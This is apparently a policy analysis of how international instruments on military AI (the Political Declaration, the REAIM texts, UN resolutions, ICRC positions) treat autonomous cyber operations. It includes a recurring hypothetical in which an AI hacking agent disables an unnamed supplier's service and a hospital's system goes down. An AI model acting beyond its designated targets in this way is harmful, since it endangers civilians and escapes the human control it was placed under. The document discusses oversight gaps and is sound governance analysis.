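None of the Declaration's ten measures requires a person to approve a particular target or effect. Most concern preparation. States should test their systems rigorously, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee systems whose use could have serious consequences. The training should help people resist automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine recommends. Such training is relevant to a supervisor who has 30 seconds to approve an agent's proposal, but it does little to make up for the lack of time.

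Paragraph H is harder to reconcile with language-model agents. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and a general-purpose model isn't limited to such uses. An armed force could comply by defining the use of the agent it builds from the model, such as disabling one type of server on an enemy's military networks. Complying would be harder if the agent's orders were to find any way into a network. Steene and Jenks point out that engineers who work from a vague purpose are more likely to build something that behaves in unintended ways.

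The Declaration also contains ideas that the Geneva group removed from its report in September 2026. It covers the development of AI systems as well as their use, refers to ethics, and calls for data sources and design procedures that defence personnel can audit. The United States promoted these ideas in 2023 but, under a different president, was among the governments that insisted on cutting them in Geneva. The change of administration may fully explain the reversal, but governments also accept such wording more readily in a voluntary text than in one that might become a treaty. This is a practical argument for the voluntary route, which at least keeps the ideas in a published text that dozens of governments have endorsed.

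However, the audits are internal. Steene and Jenks stress that nobody outside a state's defence establishment has to understand or check the documentation. An audit might show a ministry why its agent disabled a supplier's service, but the supplier and the hospital would have no right to see the result.

The Seoul text is closer to the language of the weapons debate. It calls for appropriate human involvement whenever armed forces develop or use AI, and it mentions human judgement and control in connection with the use of force. A government that does not regard a six-hour outage as "force" could therefore accept the whole text but conclude that its strongest wording on control does not apply to the outage.

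### The air-defence network and the hospital

Suppose the commander in the air-defence example serves a government that has endorsed the Declaration and all three REAIM texts. Military lawyers have reviewed the agent, and a senior official has approved its deployment. Engineers have tested it on simulated networks, the operators have finished their training, and the commander can stop it at any time. The agent then disables the supplier's service that nobody had named, and the hospital loses its system.

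It would be hard to show that this government had broken any specific promise. The texts don't require anyone to find out which civilians depend on the command network. They don't require the agent to stop when it reaches a third party's system, or require a person to approve going further. They also set no limits on the types of target, the duration of an operation or the number of machines, all of which appeared in the Geneva draft of December 2025.

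The best argument that the government fell short rests on paragraph J, whose examples of safeguards include "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". Steene and Jenks add that safeguards should be as stringent as the possible consequences are serious. Because the loss of a hospital's system is very serious, a careful lawyer could conclude that an agent working among shared suppliers needs a strong safeguard, such as an order to stop and ask a person. But the paragraph calls only for "appropriate" safeguards, and its examples of a response are disengaging or deactivating the system. The government could reply that it had a stop command, although the supplier's service would already be down by the time anyone used it.

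The REAIM texts would have their effect after a hospital outage, when the government could not blame the machine. That has some value, but the hospital needs protection from the outage more than a later admission of responsibility.

The UN resolutions contain no instructions for a commander. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the main request of the 2025 text, that states pursue national, regional and global "efforts to address the opportunities and challenges" of military AI. International humanitarian law would bind the commander with or without these texts. If the outage counts as an attack, that law's duty to take precautions is considerably more demanding than anything in the Declaration.

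### More votes at the UN, fewer signatures at the summits

Support for the military AI resolution in the First Committee rose from 166 votes in 2025 to 171 in 2026, while the number of states endorsing the REAIM summit texts fell from about 60 in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña. China endorsed only the first of the three summit texts, the United States endorsed the first two, and Russia endorsed none.

The American change is more surprising, because the United States had written the Political Declaration and voted for the UN resolution in 2024. In November 2025 it voted against the next resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its delegation argued that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution did little more than arrange a meeting. If the United States objects to the meeting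 because of what it might lead to, milder wording is unlikely to change its vote.

Resolutions also tend to win more votes when they demand less. At the same session, the General Assembly voted on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons and demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over them. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom voted against, although neither had opposed the general resolution. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear disarmament divides governments for reasons unrelated to AI, and the demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Still, a resolution that required human approval for disruptive cyber operations would probably lose votes in a similar way among the states that conduct them.

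The Assembly has an advantage over the CCW in Geneva because it can act by majority vote. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. A few weeks later, the CCW's parties, who need consensus, settled for much less because of Russian opposition, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

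The UN General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a vote. It did so in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which now exists, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on hacking agents could end up the same way, and it would not restrain the United States, Russia or Israel. It might still be more useful than the nuclear precedent suggests, because any country can assemble a hacking agent while very few can build a nuclear weapon, so a promise from the other 160 or so governments would restrain more potential users.

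### What the Geneva exchange discussed

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Its mandate, which UNODA reproduces, included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", so a delegate could have proposed a rule on autonomous cyber operations without any argument about scope.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a discussion mostly about conventional military operations. Speakers discussed targeting systems, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. They also discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Some warned about AI in nuclear command. Their main worry was that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary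 pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

Klare's account does not mention cyber operations. It is a short news article, so someone may well have raised them at the talks, but a serious proposal on hacking agents would have been newsworthy, especially so soon after AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview. The broad scope of the talks seems to have made little difference. Delegates in the Geneva weapons group could say that software was outside their mandate. Those at the June exchange had no such limit, yet they too talked mainly about finding and striking physical targets.

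Since then there have been signs of more attention, though not from governments. UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI for 22 October 2026, for companies and researchers as well as states. A dpa-AFX news report on the announcement, *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, includes "orchestrating cyber-attacks" among the tasks that armed forces give to AI, although the phrase appears to be the reporter's. The forum is to work on responsible behaviour by industry, misuse by armed groups, and a shared vocabulary for terms such as autonomy. The vocabulary could be useful, since Pytlak asked for common terms in 2018.

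The work on industry could also reach some of the companies that the military texts leave out. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR plans to consult software developers and investors as well as defence firms, and that the resulting guidelines will be voluntary. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but he disclosed that the institute's new centre on AI has received money from all five major nuclear powers. These include the United States and Russia, which do not want the General Assembly to regulate the subject.

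### A third process

The common complaint that new forums divide attention has some force here. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found that AI was on the agendas of many intergovernmental bodies in 2025, inside and outside the UN, and noted that talks on autonomous weapons had spread from Geneva to New York. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) described the recent UN discussions as adding one more forum. A small foreign ministry now has to follow the expert group on autonomous weapons, the Global Mechanism on cyber, the REAIM summits and, if the Assembly approves it, the structured dialogue. The weapons and cyber processes were already failing to address autonomous hacking adequately, and a third process gives delegates in each another forum to which they can defer the issue.

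The separation is less complete than when Vignard described it. The General Assembly's First Committee oversees the cyber talks and adopts the resolutions on military AI, so a country's New York mission may handle both. The Netherlands, for example, sponsors the military AI resolution and has chaired the weapons group. A government in that position could propose the same sentence on human approval in all three forums.

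The broad scope of the military AI texts is probably worth using for something more limited than a new treaty. States that endorse the Political Declaration already promise to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". A government could meet that promise by publishing its rules for approving disruptive cyber operations, including what an agent must do when it reaches a system nobody has named. It would not need to define a weapon or get anyone else's consent. The endorsers have also agreed to refine the measures or add new ones, so a few of them could turn a shared practice into an eleventh measure. The United States wrote the declaration and would be the obvious government to start, but it has since voted against the UN resolution and stayed away from the Geneva exchange.

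## Who wants cyber inside the autonomous weapons rules, who does not, and why

Hardly any of the organisations that shape the Geneva talks have asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons to either include or exclude cyber operations. The Pentagon's weapons directive is still the clearest stated exclusion. Most other bodies treat cyber as a separate subject or don't mention it. Their silence is weak evidence of opposition, because people who write about drones may not be thinking about malware.

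### The Red Cross

The ICRC has come closest to counting software as an autonomous weapon. In the position paper that first called for binding rules, the ICRC (2021) listed "autonomous cyber weapons" among the systems that could become autonomous weapons in future, along with autonomous tanks and small armed drones with facial recognition. This is a passing remark in a background section, and none of the paper's three recommendations mentions cyber. But it helps in interpreting the paper's definition of an autonomous weapon, which strikes in response to information from sensors and a generalised "target profile". The ICRC apparently thought malware could meet this definition, since it would otherwise have had no reason to list cyber weapons, though a lawyer could argue that malware has no sensors.

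The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes it easier to argue that cyber capabilities fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. It describes sensors that measure phenomena "such as heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight", as well as acoustic and electromagnetic signals. An agent that reads a list of files doesn't measure anything in that sense. "Such as" leaves the list open, but the definition now fits a missile much better than a computer program.

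Elsewhere the ICRC has usually kept the subjects apart. Its 2019 report on contemporary armed conflicts discussed cyber operations, autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and outer space under separate headings, but applied the same law to all of them. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, from the same year, suggested that some cyber tools, including a system that defends a network and automatically launches counter-attacks, might be "digital autonomous weapons" and raise similar questions about human control. The ICRC's undated *Frequently asked questions* page on military AI lists autonomous weapons and AI in cyber operations as separate concerns.

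In July 2026 the ICRC asked states to consider whether existing law protects people well enough from "increasingly autonomous ICT capabilities" or whether additional limits are needed. It made the request in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a paper for the UN's Global Mechanism on cyber. Its legal adviser Noa Schreuer repeated the request in New York on 22 July, in a statement the ICRC published as *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). But the ICRC's August paper for the UN weapons group did not mention cyber.

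The ICRC was clearly thinking about autonomous hacking that summer, so its silence on the subject in August looks like a decision to raise it in New York and keep the Geneva text focused. It demands a treaty on physical weapons, but on cyber it has so far asked only whether new limits are necessary. In August it insisted that states not reduce the scope of paragraph 25, which suggests that it might object to an express exclusion of software, but this is an inference.

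### UNIDIR and SIPRI

UNIDIR took sole responsibility for the views in its 2017 paper, so the paper's opposition to merging the two sets of talks counts as the institute's own position, though an old one. The paper opposed the merger on legal and diplomatic grounds. On the technology, Vignard quoted Alessandro Guarino, who wrote in 2013 that a software agent and a robot differ mainly in the environment where they operate. She also answered the objection that cyberattacks are not "lethal" by citing Stuxnet's physical effects and arguing that such effects could directly kill people.

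UNIDIR's later work has mostly treated cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. *Exploring the AI-ICT Security Nexus* (2024) covers how AI helps attackers and defenders on networks. UNIDIR's 2026 field manual for the weapons talks has no cyber category. This gives delegates little help in thinking about software, but the omission is not a recommendation to exclude it.

In SIPRI's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen examined cyber weapons separately from AI and robotics, but under the same duty to review new weapons. The measures for human control that SIPRI later developed with the ICRC could apply to cyber weapons as well as to AI and robotics.

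After interviewing representatives from all the UN's regional groups, Blanchard and Goussac warned in a 2025 study for SIPRI that states may be missing a chance to align the autonomous weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI. They recommended that policy on autonomous weapons take account of the risks common to all uses of AI "in decisions to use force". Those uses could include an agent sent to wreck a power station, though an agent that deletes records is a less clear case. They also advised governments to build on the Geneva rolling text, so they propose coordination between forums, which does not require a wider treaty.

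### The campaign against killer robots

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign's August briefing for governments, does not mention cyber. The campaign asks for a one-year negotiation, rules on meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants negotiators to take up "other issues currently not under discussion" in the expert group. These could include cyber, but nothing in the briefing indicates that the campaign had it in mind.

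In a joint statement in November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots described autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Article 36 has taken a similar approach. Richard Moyes, one of its directors, argued in *Target Profiles* (2019) for building rules around the patterns that cause a weapon to apply force when its sensors detect them. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) nevertheless welcomed a draft definition that did not mention sensors, on the grounds that it broadly matched the scope that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots had proposed.

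The focus on sensors follows from the campaign's moral argument. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that a weapon that kills people after processing data about them violates their dignity. People who hold this view have good reason to focus on weapons that find and kill people. None of the three groups appears to have asked governments to exclude cyber.

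### Legal scholars

Lawyers have considered the connection more directly than the campaigners have. The main collection is *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), which Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga edited for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Its contributors mostly ask how existing law applies, rather than whether states should negotiate new law in Geneva. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland discuss how armed forces should carry out legal reviews of autonomous cyber capabilities. Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri adapt a method for evaluating the ethics of robots to "disembodied" systems. Both chapters suggest that much of the thinking about autonomous weapons is useful for software, which is a weaker claim than that a single treaty should cover both.

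Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias went further in treating software as a weapon. Their *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) applied the doctrine that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes to such software.

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that autonomy needs special cyber rules. It concludes that autonomy has little bearing on the many unsettled questions about how those two areas of law apply to hacking, and mainly makes an operation's consequences harder to predict. This is a strong point about peacetime law, since an unlawful intrusion is unlawful whoever or whatever carries it out. But acknowledging that unpredictability gives the other side considerable support, because unpredictable effects are one of the ICRC's two main reasons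 for wanting to ban some autonomous weapons.

The table separates what each actor has stated about cyber from what it has left unsaid.

| Actor and date | Treatment of cyber | Stated or silent |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 and 2023 | Exempts autonomous cyber capabilities from its weapons directive | Stated exclusion |
| Vignard for UNIDIR, 2017 | Opposes merging the talks, but expects debates on human control to affect cyber | Stated |
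| Schmitt, 2020 | Finds that autonomy changes little in the law on sovereignty and intervention | Stated, without addressing the Geneva text |
| ICRC, 2021 | Names autonomous cyber weapons as possible future autonomous weapons | Stated, but only in passing |
| Blanchard and Goussac for SIPRI, 2025 | Want the weapons talks aligned with talks on military AI | Stated on military AI in general |
| ICRC, July 2026 | Asks the UN cyber talks to consider additional limits | Stated |
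| ICRC, August 2026 | Does not raise cyber with the weapons group | Silent |
| Stop Killer Robots, August 2026 | Does not raise cyber | Silent |

### The arguments for including cyber

Supporters of inclusion can start from the ICRC's 2021 explanation that one can recognise an autonomous weapon by asking whether a person chooses the specific target. The commander in the air-defence example did not choose the supplier's service, just as the operator of a loitering munition may not choose the particular radar it hits. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC added that users must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They can do this only by limiting the number of possible outcomes, which is hard inside an unfamiliar network, so the reasoning applies at least as strongly to software.

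Opponents can accept all this and still reject a common rule. A limit on area or on the number of engagements protects civilians reasonably well from a drone but, as the hospital example showed, may do little to restrain a software agent. A commander who followed every measure written for missiles might therefore feel safer than the facts justified. This is a good reason to write different measures for cyber operations, but not to let software choose targets unsupervised.

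A second argument is that excluding cyber capabilities would leave a gap. If a treaty required human control over missiles and drones but did not cover malware, an armed force could avoid that requirement by disabling a radar with a software agent instead of a missile. Only the treaty's additional safeguards would be lost, but those are the main reason for having a treaty.

The strongest argument against including cyber is that civilians might benefit if armed forces used software instead of missiles. The ICRC acknowledges that military cyber capabilities can let armed forces achieve their aims without necessarily hurting civilians or physically damaging civilian infrastructure. A six-hour outage is usually better than a bombed command post, and stricter rules on software could lead commanders to use explosives instead. This argument is most convincing for precise operations with temporary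 effects. It is much weaker for an agent loose among shared suppliers, because the people at risk may be far from the military target.

Cyberattacks can kill, although the evidence comes from attacks by human criminals, not autonomous agents. In June 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The link between an attack and a death can be hard to prove. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused her death.

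The London case closely resembles the air-defence example, because the attackers hit a supplier and the harm reached a hospital patient. It supports human control over operations that could interrupt medical care. But it gives less support for treating the software as a "lethal" weapon, since several causes contributed to the death and the attackers had not selected the patient.

### The arguments against including cyber

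Most cyber operations injure no one. Spies copy files, and even destructive attacks usually damage only computers. A treaty that applied rules written for lethal weapons to all cyber operations would be far too broad.

A lack of human casualties distinguishes software from physical autonomous weapons less clearly than it seems to. The ICRC reported in 2021 that it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines. Armed forces mostly used them against missiles, radars and vehicles. A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile may injure nobody, yet few people would exclude it from the definition for that reason.

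Opponents can answer that the same gun could kill anyone who got in its way, while a program that locks accounts cannot. This distinction is fair and matches the September 2026 test of capability. It also suggests including only operations that could destroy equipment or stop essential services. The casualty figures are a good argument against covering all hacking, but they do not settle whether a treaty should cover an attack on a hospital's power supply.

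The argument from dignity gives stronger support to a narrow treaty. In the campaigners' view, a drone that recognises a human shape and fires treats a person as an object to be sorted. An agent that shuts down a server may cause a death, even an unlawful one, but it does not choose the victim. Critics who think machine killing is wrong in itself can therefore consistently support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people without having a strong view on malware.

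But dignity explains only part of what supporters want from a treaty. The ICRC relies on it mainly for its proposed ban on weapons aimed at people. Its proposals to ban unpredictable weapons and restrict the rest are based largely on protecting civilians and complying with the law of war. Those reasons also apply to a hacking agent whose operators cannot tell which services it will disable. If dignity were the only basis for regulation, a treaty would exclude software, but it would also exclude autonomous weapons that attack radars and tanks, which almost every proposed treaty would restrict.

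Diplomats worry, more practically, that a wider scope could make a fragile negotiation fail. States needed a week of cuts to agree on even the November 2026 mandate, and the ICRC afterwards regretted that they had missed the opportunity for an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A proposal to add cyber would give governments that dislike the project a respectable reason to delay it, and would force delegates to reopen the definition they finished in September.

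Supporters of inclusion can reply that Russia and the United States resisted binding rules even with cyber left out, so excluding it may not be worth much as a concession. Campaigners have also considered ways round the veto. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 for a separate treaty process, like those governments had used for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference. By September 2026, 70 parties favoured negotiations, which would be enough if they all backed a specific proposal.

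Article 8 would not necessarily remove the veto. A conference convened this way has to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus. A treaty outside the CCW would avoid the veto, but including cyber could divide the treaty's own supporters. Pakistan, for example, might oppose a clause that seemed to legitimise military hacking. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but they might not all accept one that covered cyber. Including cyber therefore puts the negotiation at risk in any forum, but this objection concerns timing and tactics, and could disappear once states have a treaty that they can add to.

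### A narrow treaty and a wider principle

One compromise is to keep the treaty limited to physical weapons and apply the principle of human control to cyber operations outside the treaty. Vignard's 2017 paper is the clearest early source for this position, but she supports only part of it. She presented the Geneva debate's effect on cyber operations as a consequence to watch for and did not explicitly recommend that effect.

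The ICRC comes closer to holding the whole position. It wants the Geneva talks to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it has asked the cyber talks in New York to consider extra limits on autonomous capabilities. In its 2019 paper on AI, it also called for human judgement in cyber operations. Blanchard and Goussac offer some support by asking for coherence between the weapons talks and those on military AI. Among governments, South Africa comes nearest because it is open to a cyber norm on AI-powered operations, although that norm would not necessarily require human control.

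In wartime, the principle of human control can easily extend to cyber operations. The September 2026 report bases it on the need to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs cyberattacks as well as missile strikes. If a person must judge whether a missile would cause excessive civilian harm, a person must also make that judgment before an agent cuts the power to a town. Governments could put this point into guidance on existing law without agreeing that the agent is a weapon. They could use, for example, the document on cyber operations that more than 100 states and other participants have been discussing in a global initiative on the law of war. In July the ICRC urged the Global Mechanism to consider that document once it is finished.

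The compromise works less well in peacetime, when the Geneva report's main legal reason for human control does not apply. The principle would then need another justification, such as preventing accidental escalation or damage in third countries. The Global Mechanism in New York is the natural place to make that case, but it also works by consensus, so moving the subject there would not prevent a veto.

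A treaty limited to physical weapons could even weaken the principle of human control. Lawyers sometimes read a rule that covers one case as deliberately leaving out others. A government accused of letting an AI agent choose its targets could argue that states had discussed human control for more than a decade and deliberately required it only for physical weapons. The treaty's drafters could prevent this by stating that nothing in the treaty implies less need for human control over other military uses of AI. This would not bring cyber into the treaty or require a definition of a cyber weapon. But Russia and the United States would have to accept the statement without objecting, and both have already opposed stronger language on human control for the weapons that the treaty would cover.
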